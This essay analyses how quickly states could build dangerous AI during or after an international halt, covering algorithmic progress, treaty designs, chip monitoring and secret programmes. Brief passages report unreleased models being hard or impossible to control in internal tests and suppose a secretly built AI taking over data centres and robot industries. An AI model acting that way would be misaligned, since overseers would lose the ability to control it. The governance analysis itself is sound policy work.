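Better methods reduce the training compute a state needs, but estimates of how fast they do so differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the reduction at three- to fourfold a year. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measured how fast the price of running models at a given level of performance fell, then removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. That is a different quantity from training compute, so its agreement with the other two estimates may be partly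 coincidence.

A common way to estimate how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for training is to pick a test score, find the first model that reached it, and find each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives the rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated a 16-fold reduction a year from the median score level, or about 60-fold from a weighted average. Estimates for individual score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, partly because some lines pass through only a few models.

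The study's overall forecast for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the method unreliable and pointed out that later models are more likely to have been tuned for the tests. But the critic's own prediction for one test score was a fall of about 13-fold in a year, so the disagreement was smaller than it had seemed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a similar estimate of about tenfold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

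The MIRI study measures catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach a capability level falls after someone first reaches it. Followers know that the level can be reached and can often train on the leader's outputs. Progress may be slower at the frontier, where nobody has yet reached the next level. A state can therefore expect something like the catch-up rate only if it wants an ability that some model already has.

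Researchers also disagree about whether small developers benefit from better algorithms as much as large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models, removed one modern technique at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same performance. Most techniques cut the compute needed by less than half. All the techniques together made a small model about eight times as efficient as an older design, compared with the 22 times predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

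They then compared designs at different scales. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one word at a time, while the Transformer, the basis of today's language models, handles many words at once. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the researchers raised the performance target, and they extrapolated it to 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. The switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data together account for 88% of the gains they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a compatible result from a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

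Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that for developers limited to a small, fixed amount of compute, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 13 months, instead of every seven or eight. The slower rate matters for a state with few chips. The paper concludes that a cap on training runs would work better than treaty writers have assumed, and that treaties have less need to ban research.

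| Assumed rate | Time for the compute requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|
| Halving every 13 months (Forethought, small fixed compute) | 43 months |
| 3-fold a year (older estimates) | 25 months |
| 10-fold a year (Epoch AI) | 12 months |
| 20-fold a year (MIRI) | 9 months |

A tenfold fall would cut the 290-day run to 29 days, so the choice of row can change a breakout estimate by months.

Epoch AI has doubts about the top row. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at up to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23, a factor of 100,000. They also left out gains from better data and from training after the main run. Models improved a good deal in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Forethought itself says the evidence on reinforcement learning is inconclusive. An analyst should probably assume that a state with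 a small cluster would progress more slowly, but basing a treaty on the 43-month figure would be rash.

### Whether skilled people are the scarce input

No reliable count exists of the people who could run a frontier training effort. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model lists about 200 names, not all of them researchers, which suggests that a project needs hundreds of people rather than many thousands. Epoch AI thinks the best of the people who could run such an effort probably work for the companies with the most chips. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for prices. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

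Much of what skilled AI developers know isn't in any paper. They have learned how to keep a training run on thousands of chips from failing halfway, which data to leave out and which promising ideas don't work. Some of this knowledge spreads when people talk or change jobs, and outsiders can work out some of the rest themselves.

According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind revealed only the outline of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but a small academic team built a similar system within seven months. The team's system scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Missing know-how may explain part of that difference, but the team also used about half as much compute.

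Some developers of language models have also caught up quickly. OpenAI announced o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released its rival R1 the following January, and Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that R1 used a tenth of the training compute. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that some Chinese developers started work on such models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many took just six months to approach the best open ones. If experience at a frontier company were the scarcest input, these newcomers should have needed much longer.

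AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* offers an explanation based on industry conversations. A developer distils a frontier model, then spends $1 million to $2 million on expert-labelled data, aiming for 80% to 90% of the model's ability at a fifth to a tenth of the cost. This approach relies less on elite experience of the main training run. The account is hearsay, but it fits how quickly the newcomers caught up.

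These cases don't show that any state could do the same. The Chinese followers could recruit from a very large pool of engineers, and a small country might not find 200 suitable people at any salary. They were also catching up with models that already existed. Epoch AI notes that many of the most important inventions, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from developers with a lot of compute. Having many chips doesn't guarantee success either. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, but its best open model is about three months behind Moonshot's.

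For a large country trying to catch up, chips are probably scarcer than skilled people. A small country may be short of both. Any state that has to go beyond the best existing model needs people who can invent as well as copy, and there is much less evidence on how many there are.

AI agents are starting to fill some of these jobs. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project completed very-high-effort pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But when Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, it concluded that they could not yet automate the organisation (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Even millions of AI agents doing research might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up a problem and combining the results.

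A state that lacks programmers can already fill part of the gap with open weights. 佘 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on a demanding test for coding agents, less than a point below Claude Opus 5.5. But each copy of the model needs dozens of chips, so a state that uses AI in place of engineers will have fewer chips left for experiments.

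## How do halting states compare with states outside the agreement?

States that join a halt will often have shorter breakout times than states outside the agreement, because they usually keep the AI resources they stop using. Their chips sit in data centres that already have power, their companies hold the weights of their best models, and their researchers remember how they trained those models. A government that changed its mind would mostly have to order work to resume. Most states outside the agreement are free to race, but they have few of these resources and would first have to collect chips, sites and people.

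How much shorter depends on what the agreement lets its members keep.

### What a halting state keeps

The lightest kind of agreement stops only large training runs. Finke assumes one between China and the members of NATO. Each state accepts a limit on training compute, but none can switch off another's data centres, and the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. Finke hopes for stronger enforcement and chose the weaker kind as a pessimistic case. A leading state would keep all its chips and could go on experimenting below the limit, so when it left the agreement, it might have little to do except start a large training run.

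MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is much stricter. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models with more than 10^23 FLOP. They add the second limit because 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and nobody can recall the ones whose weights are public. Anyone seeking approval for a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the training code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

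Members would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared site. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but the search would still be big. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's count of more than 60 very large data centres, finished or under construction. They account for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's AI computing power, leaving some 32 million elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite hard to find.

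Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing, for example by measuring their power use and network traffic. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so the inspectors could require slow connections that make training impractical. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

Even so, members would keep a large reserve of chips. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 83 minutes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this makes breakout time too short. They answer that strong monitoring and the will to enforce the rules should be enough, and that chips in a few known places are easier to watch and disable. But gathering the chips could also help a state that cheats. China's chips are spread over many sites,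 which hampers large training runs, and the treaty's technical body could order China to concentrate them.

Several of the treaty's clauses deal with breakout. Its governing council, which at first consists of the United States and China, could cap the yearly output of AI chips so that no member builds up a stock to race with. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or destroy its large clusters and chip-making equipment. It would then have less AI hardware than many states outside the treaty. A government that meant to race would probably not follow these rules, so the clause is useful mainly because leaving with the chips would reveal that intention.

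Other members could then respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. But the council decides only by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself, and the other would have to act on its own.

A third design destroys weights or chips, which have very different effects on breakout time. If the United States deleted a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train but kept the data, code and chips, Colossus 2 could repeat the main training run in about 25 days. A state with few chips would need much longer to retrain the model, though it could fall back on open-weight models.

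Scrapping the chips would set everyone back for years. Scher and colleagues think that without the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure. They give no calculation, and the time would be shorter if better methods let developers use far fewer chips. China's long effort to make its own lithography machines suggests that the estimate is at least plausible. Scher and colleagues rejected scrapping the chips because the world would lose the benefits of the AI it already has.

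They also mention ways to keep the chips but make them harder to misuse. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing a licence. Members could also put data centres in third countries, which would seize them if the owner left the agreement. Dependable locks on the chips don't exist yet, and developing them would take two to five years, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

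### How fast a leader could resume

A halt that began now would start from models the public has never used. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a research version of Claude, to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and some want to keep future ones inside the companies.

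An outsider who estimated the American breakout time from public models would therefore overestimate it. The usual estimate that China lags by about seven months has the same weakness, since it rests on models that outsiders can test. If the companies did stop releasing their best models, rivals would know even less about the American position and could no longer distil from those models. But the sources also told Mills that these models are difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. A government that resumed development from them might quickly reach a dangerous capability but be unable to use it.

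MIRI's draft also has this problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research by much, so a treaty could concentrate on training. They warned that once a model could do so, inspectors would also have to police what people used it for, which is far more intrusive. OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, and the unreleased models are stronger. A treaty signed today would probably need checks on use from the start.

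A pause in training also sets a leader back by much less time than the pause lasts. Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which adds that this estimate is probably slightly too low.

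The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues, and the company can presumably use the idle chips for experiments. On this estimate, it would recover about 94% of the lost time. The estimate comes from a simulation, and the share wouldn't hold for a halt of several years, because researchers would eventually need new large models to work with. It is still a strong reason to doubt the lightest design, because a leader whose researchers kept working through a ban on large runs would have most of the preparation done when the ban ended.

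Lifland expects longer delays from rules on how companies use finished models. If companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to improve its successors, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept the wait in place throughout. All these estimates are medians with a wide spread. The waits have a larger effect than the training delay because they apply to every new model and slow the research itself.

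### When an outsider starts to build

Finke bases the proposed four-month notice period on the case of an outsider that was far behind and starts building a data centre for training at the treaty's limit. The outsider isn't bound by that limit and can exceed it once the data centre is ready. Members can't exceed it until their notice of withdrawal has run out, so the notice period should be no longer than the outsider's building time.

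Suppose the members learn of the site on the day work begins and give notice at once. In month 4, the outsider switches on its chips and the members become free to train. They already have larger sites, so they can start a larger run that day. If they learn of the site two months late, they become free in month 6, when the outsider finishes a two-month run. Under the 12 months' notice in MIRI's draft, even members who learned of the site at once would be bound until six months after the outsider had its model.

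The four-month figure assumes that members spot the construction early, that construction doesn't get faster, and that members can't reliably prevent or predict an outsider's purchase of chips. Finke notes that large-scale monitoring of chips might change the last assumption.

The assumption about the treaty's limit probably affects the notice period most. Finke sets the limit at roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. MIRI's limit is far lower. A thousand H100s can reach it within a month and would use only about 1 MW, so a state outside the agreement could put them in an existing building. With almost no construction needed, the same reasoning would give a notice period close to zero. If the limit were high enough to need a new gigawatt site, the fastest planned build time would give 12 months' notice.

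Four months' notice of withdrawal isn't unusual for a treaty. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, so most require more. The START nuclear treaty of 1991 required six months, and its successor, New START, required three. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, members would refuse to sell the same outsider chips and, if everything else failed, would destroy its data centre. They would then never have to leave the treaty to race. Governments would probably find Finke's version easier to sign, since it doesn't require them to bomb a data centre. But one determined outsider can end Finke's halt, because the members that leave to stay ahead will be racing again. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China halted,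 with no enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would undo the halt in "a couple of years".

### Four actors compared

The table below gives illustrative times, not forecasts, for four actors to build a hypothetical dangerous model, counted from the decision to race. The two halting states follow MIRI's draft agreement, with their chips in monitored sites and their AI research stopped.

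| Actor | Holdings | Rough range | Input that binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, inside | 32 million H100-equivalents, powered sites, the strongest weights | 5–19 months | Organising the project |
| China, inside | 4 million H100-equivalents, strong weights, large staff | 11–32 months | Chips for research |
| China, outside | The same, with research under way | 10–26 months | Chips for research |
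| Middle power, outside | 400,000 H100-equivalents, open weights, few specialists | 43–88 months | Chips for research and training |

Training the model takes 10^27 FLOP, and the research beforehand would take 7 to 18 months on 500,000 H100-equivalents. Each government gives the project one-eighth of its country's chips, or 4 million in the United States, 500,000 in China and 50,000 in the middle power. With a research elasticity of one half, the American project does its research 2.8 times as fast as China's, and the middle power's research takes 3.2 times as long as China's. The times below are in months.

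| Actor | Mobilising | Research | Main run | Further training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, inside | 1–6 | 2–6 | 1 | 1–6 | 5–19 |
| China, inside | 1–6 | 7–18 | 2 | 1–6 | 11–32 |
| China, outside | 0 | 7–18 | 2 | 1–6 | 10–26 |
| Middle power, outside | 1–6 | 22–57 | 19 | 1–6 | 43–88 |

The American project does its main run at Colossus 2. China and the middle power can prepare a site while they do the research, so building adds to their totals only if it takes longer than the research. The middle power has about 1% of the world's chips, which makes it fairly well equipped for a middle power. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles in large AI clusters, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes a share of around 5% for the whole of Europe in 2031.

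The order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers in them, because if the research turns out to be hard, it will be hard for every state. A research elasticity of 0.25 would change the American range to 7–24 months and the middle power's to 33–63 months. An elasticity of 1 would change them to 4–15 and 91–211 months. The United States remains fastest and the middle power slowest in every case. The Chinese figures stay the same because the research times are based on a project of China's size.

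More chips would speed up the American project only slightly. If the government gave it half the country's chips instead of an eighth, the range would fall from 5–19 months to 4–16. The government would have plenty of computing power to draw on, since Epoch AI points out that the top AI companies leave a lot of the world's supply unused.

The design of the halt matters more. Under a ban on large training runs alone, the research could already be complete when the United States decided to race. With at most a month for mobilising, it would then need only two to eight months. If the agreement had scrapped the chips and the factories, it would need the decade or more that Scher and colleagues suggest.

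China's two rows, inside and outside the agreement, are surprisingly close. Joining adds a few months of reorganisation to its breakout time, but membership could later shorten that time. Under MIRI's draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while outsiders could expect to be refused. An excluded China would have to rely mainly on Huawei. If membership let China double its stock of chips, which would take about two months of Nvidia's production, its breakout time inside the halt would fall from 11–32 months to 8–26. The cap on chip output could prevent this, but only if both members of the council agreed to the cap.

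The bigger difference is when the research starts. Chinese companies outside a halt wouldn't wait for a government decision, and might have done half the research by the time their government made one. Under a halt, those companies would have stopped, and inspectors would be in their data centres.

The table understates how long the states that are behind would take, because its estimates are based on the same amount of research for all four. China and the middle power would start from weaker models and have to catch up, which in Gan's main scenario takes twice as long as the raw lead. The middle power's three and a half to seven years is also longer than the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect for the next developer after China. They assume that nobody enforces the halt elsewhere, while the table's estimate is based on the middle power getting no new chips, and it could take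 years less if someone were willing to sell it some.

### Reassurance and threat

Halting is less risky for a government that could restart quickly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. In the illustration, the United States finishes five months sooner than a China outside the agreement if everything goes fast, and seven months sooner if everything goes slowly. It could therefore start five to seven months after China began a sprint and still finish at about the same time. This weakens the objection, provided that China hasn't already done much of the research. It doesn't address Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can build it safely.

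Lifland's plan makes sense only if American companies can restart AI research quickly after a pause. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research, as slowly as they could without losing.

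Beijing sees the same figures as a threat, because if China stops, its partner could leave the agreement and have the dangerous model in roughly half the time China would need. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for that worry. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five of Britain's or America's, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving.

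Equalizing restart times would be expensive for the United States. To slow its research to China's speed, it would have to cut its stock from 32 million H100-equivalents to 4 million. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 28 million it gave up would be worth $875 billion. Newer chips cost less for the same computing power, so the real loss would be smaller, but Washington would still be very unlikely to agree.

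Switches that let each side disable the other's clusters would reassure China with much less sacrifice. But the United States would lose some of its protection against a state outside the agreement, because it could rely on its chips only if China left them running.

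## How long would a secret programme take?

A member that doesn't trust its partner not to restart could also cheat without leaving the agreement. It would let inspectors into its declared data centres and develop AI secretly somewhere else, as the US government long thought Iran would do with its nuclear programme. A secret AI programme would probably be much slower than an open breakout, because the state could use only chips that it had never declared. The most detailed published estimate is that it would take more than a decade, but plausible changes to the estimate's assumptions reduce that to a few years.

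### What secrecy costs

In the comparison of four actors, China under a halt takes 500,000 H100-equivalents from monitored sites for its project. A secret project can't do that without alerting the inspectors. Each time its chip supply halves, training takes twice as long, and research takes 41% longer, assuming a research elasticity of one half.

Secrecy also rules out the largest sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so 500,000 in one place would need about 650 MW. Analysts already know about Horinger, which has one-sixth as much computing power. Smaller sites attract less attention, but splitting a training run between them slows it down.

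Third, a programme is easier to keep secret with a small staff, but a small staff gets less research done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check that states follow rules on large-scale AI, meaning the use of thousands of chips for months. Three of them rely on staff and need no new technology: protecting whistleblowers, interviewing employees and ordinary intelligence work. Their success depends on how many people take part in the cheating and how loyal they are. If each person has a 0.5% chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 78% with 300 people and 22% with 50. AI agents that do the work of engineers will weaken these checks.

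### The Chinese project in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario describing what its authors think governments should do. Under their recommended plan, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to locate all AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit, and the system is working by early 2030. AI goes on improving under a cap that both governments raise together, so the plan isn't a halt in the strict sense. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030.

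In the scenario, the American government makes only good decisions, but China cheats when it has a reason to. One branch follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research. The secret project gets AI that outperforms the top human experts in about 2043, and superintelligence about a year later.

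A supplement to the scenario estimates how many chips China could hide, and its main result appears in *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the project, and the discussion below it. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it well, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% range) of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as in the branch, but that figure doesn't account for the chance that someone later finds the secret project.

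The plan's timetable depends on these figures. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, so the governments have to achieve their aims for the agreement before then. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in a podcast interview that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. These figures all come from one team, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The follow-up post also says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

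Smuggling suggests that 1.5% is too low, at least for a deal signed soon. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or about 4% of the world's stock at the time. American intelligence may know where many of them are, and Chinese companies presumably use most of them in ordinary data centres. But the United States would have to find nearly two-thirds of them to bring the missing share down to 1.5%.

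### Ten years for one year's work

When the scenario came out, a reader on LessWrong was baffled that the secret project needed more than ten years to do one year of work. In the version without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2031, about a year after the deal would have been fully in force.

One author replied that compute drives much of AI progress and that the secret project would have far less compute than an open one. The reply gives the size of the gap but no estimate of how much it would slow research.

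A rough calculation, which is not the AI Futures Project's own, gives an estimate. The secret project has 500,000 chips, one two-hundredth of the roughly 100 million used for research. At an elasticity of 0.5, its research runs about 14 times slower (the square root of 200), so it needs about 14 years to make the progress the race makes in one. Its research runs about five times slower at an elasticity of 0.3, and 200 times slower at an elasticity of 1.

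Fourteen years from early 2030 is 2044, the same year as in the scenario. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out several things that the scenario includes. But the calculation does show that ten years for one year's work is a reasonable result if the elasticity is one half. If the elasticity is below about 0.43, the project would finish in less than ten years, and there is little evidence on whether the true value is above or below that.

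The time also depends on how many chips the state hides. At an elasticity of one half, a secret programme would take 22 years with 0.1% of the world's chips and six years with 1.4%, the two ends of the supplement's range.

A stronger reason to think that 14 years is too long is that no single developer would have all 100 million research chips in an open race. If the leading company had a quarter of them, the secret project would have 2% as many chips as the leader, and its research would run only seven times slower. But companies learn from each other, so the leader would also benefit from some of the research done on the other 75 million chips. A fair figure is probably between seven and 14 years.

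The LessWrong reader also asked why the project couldn't just finish "the last mile", given how advanced AI already was when the deal began. Gan's equations suggest how much the starting point matters. With a two-hundredth of the leader's chips, a fixed stock and an elasticity of one half, a project that starts from the Automated Coder would need about 37 years to reach an AI that surpasses all scientists. From halfway along the scale it would need nine years, and from three-quarters of the way just over three. (The first figure is much longer than the scenario's because the same path would take Gan's leader 32 months with a fixed stock of chips.)

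The AI Futures Project accepts this point. In a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a team member wrote that the outlook is very good if the deal starts a year before the Automated Coder milestone, as in the scenario, but that secret projects are much more worrying if the deal starts at that milestone or later. A government that signed a halt today would have to judge how close the companies' unreleased models already are to the milestone.

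Worn-out chips could slow the project further. Another LessWrong commenter believed that most AI chips fail after about five years and asked whether this had been taken into account. If the project lost a fifth of its working chips every year and could never replace them, then at an elasticity of one half it would complete only about 63% of the year's work, however long it ran. At an elasticity of 0.3, it would finish in about six years. Chips may last much longer than five years, but a project meant to run for 14 years would certainly need some spares.

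### How much progress reaches the project

All these times assume that the secret project has to discover everything itself. Under Plan A it wouldn't, because companies would have to publish how they train their models, and the project could read what they published. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that publishing these methods would improve safety research and let outsiders see whether a company was being reckless.

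The next table, also a rough calculation, shows how long the project would take to make as much progress as the race makes in a year. It counts both the project's own research and what it learns from outside. The second column assumes that nothing arrives from outside. The columns after it assume that open research continues at a tenth or half of the race's pace and that the project can use all of it.

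| Research elasticity | No outside progress | Open research at a tenth of race pace | Open research at half of race pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 years | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 5.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 1 | 200 years | 9.5 years | 2.0 years |

With no outside progress, the choice of research elasticity changes the estimated length of a secret programme by a factor of about 40. The choice hardly matters when open research runs at half of race pace, because the project gets most of its ideas from other people. Published research can therefore affect the programme's length more than the elasticity debated in the LessWrong exchange.

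Plan A describes the extent of the leak as an open question and is designed to reduce it. The open projects would improve mainly by using more compute, while regulators held back improvements in methods, because, as the paper puts it, algorithms diffuse to secret projects but compute doesn't. Regulators would also favour the kinds of improvement that are hard to copy. A huge library of practice tasks is harder to copy than a new model architecture, which can be described in a paper, and a method that works only at very large scale is little use to a project with few chips.

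Training would take a long time even if the project knew exactly what to do. Suppose the open projects published the full recipe for a dangerous model that took 10 million H100-equivalents 60 days to train. The secret project would need 1,200 days, or more than three years, to repeat the run on 500,000 H100-equivalents. The table leaves out this training time, so its shortest times apply only if the final run is small enough for the project's chips, perhaps because of better methods.

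A second LessWrong commenter asked what would stop the project from developing the methods that everyone else had agreed to avoid. Only a shortage of chips to test them on would. If one of those methods worked on a small cluster, the project could use it, while its rivals might not be free to.

### A moving frontier and a stopped one

The danger from a secret project also depends on what everyone else is doing. One of the scenario's authors made this point on LessWrong in reply to a proposal for a much stricter halt, in which governments would destroy the factories that make AI chips and many of the existing chips. The author thought this might be at least as good as Plan A, but noted that a secret project with 100,000 chips would give a state little strategic advantage under Plan A and might give it a large one if everyone else had stopped.

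At an elasticity of one half, a project with 100,000 chips out of 100 million would do research about 32 times slower than the race. In ten years, it would make by itself about as much progress as the race would make in four months. If the open frontier moved at a tenth of race pace, it would make a year's worth of race progress in that time and stay well ahead. If everyone else had stopped, the project would gain a lead of about four months.

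The author imagined such a world in 2040, with talks on restarting AI dragging on. By then the secret project has made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research, with superintelligence perhaps a few years after that. This assumes efficiency improves by 26% to 58% a year, well below the historical rate for the whole field, which Scher and colleagues put at threefold a year.

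The person who had proposed the harder halt was less worried. They argued that governments willing to blow up their own chip industries would truly fear AI and so be unlikely to attempt a secret project, and that nobody else could hide 100,000 chips. They put the chance that espionage would expose a secret project at more than 70%, and thought other states would then probably bomb it. Even a secret project that succeeded would have to build robots and factories before it could threaten anyone, which would be very visible in a world without advanced computing. Under Plan A, by contrast, a secretly built AI could try to take over existing huge data centres and robot industries.

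Another participant used game theory to answer the first of these arguments. A government that fears AI will ask for a lower cap, they said, but it still gains an advantage by slightly exceeding whatever cap the treaty sets. The proposer replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them.

The argument about factories and robots is the proposer's best, but it covers only threats that need heavy industry, and a model with Critical-level hacking ability would be a threat without a factory. How long a lead lasts also depends on what happened to the chips during the halt. Under MIRI's draft treaty, which keeps them in monitored sites, the United States could restart and build a dangerous model in perhaps 5 to 19 months, so a rival four months ahead would not stay ahead for long. If the chips and factories were gone, other states might need a decade to respond.

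### How much could a state hide, and for how long?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, gives the most detailed estimate from outside the AI Futures Project. It divides the enforcement of an AI treaty into three jobs: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, preventing new chips from going unmonitored, and finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first job to become impossible as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips.

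They think outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, if the owner didn't try to hide them. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are also far more common. The world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

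Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Their rough ceiling for the largest possible hidden cluster is about a million chips. It draws on Epoch AI's data, which links 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.1 million attributed to China without a named owner. The ceiling is a judgement, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's expectation that investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million.

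The table combines their assessments with the earlier formulas. The last column again compares the project with 100 million research chips, assuming an elasticity of one half and no outside progress.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Could a state hide them at one site? | Training run of 10^27 FLOP | One year of race progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Probably | 79 years | about 320 years |
| 10,000 | Possibly | 8 years | 100 years |
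| 100,000 | With difficulty | 290 days | 32 years |
| 1 million | Rough upper limit | 29 days | 10 years |

A project small enough to hide easily is at present too slow to matter much, unless it gets its methods from outside or starts with the weights of a model that is already close to dangerous capability. A state could speed up the work by using several sites, but other governments would then have more sites to find.

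The 10,000-chip figure is uncertain because it rests on a single analysis of public information, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues independently chose the same figure for the size of site that agencies could probably find, but that was also a judgement, and it was not tested against a government trying to hide a site.

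It is harder to estimate how soon other states would notice. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. The AI Futures Project expects the search to take longer. One of its authors thought it very likely that other states would eventually detect a project with 500,000 chips, but was less sure of this than of the plan's later safeguards. By 2040 in the scenario, the authors are very confident that no secret project exists, because of better lie detectors and ways of auditing AI without exposing private data.

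A project that is likely to be discovered can still go undetected for years. A steady 8% chance of exposure each year gives a 14-year project a total chance of about 70%, the LessWrong commenter's figure. But the chance of finding it in the first year is only 8%, and the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until about the eighth year. At the same yearly rate, a project that needed only three years, because its staff could read other people's research or had started with strong weights, would have a 78% chance of finishing undetected.

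## Why does the time shrink while a halt holds?

How long a secret programme takes also depends on when it starts. If a halt stops AI research but lets companies keep buying chips, a state that cheats in the third year has far more computing power than one that cheats on the first day, and can do the same work sooner. This can happen even if the state's best model is no better than when the halt began and its government kept every promise until it cheated.

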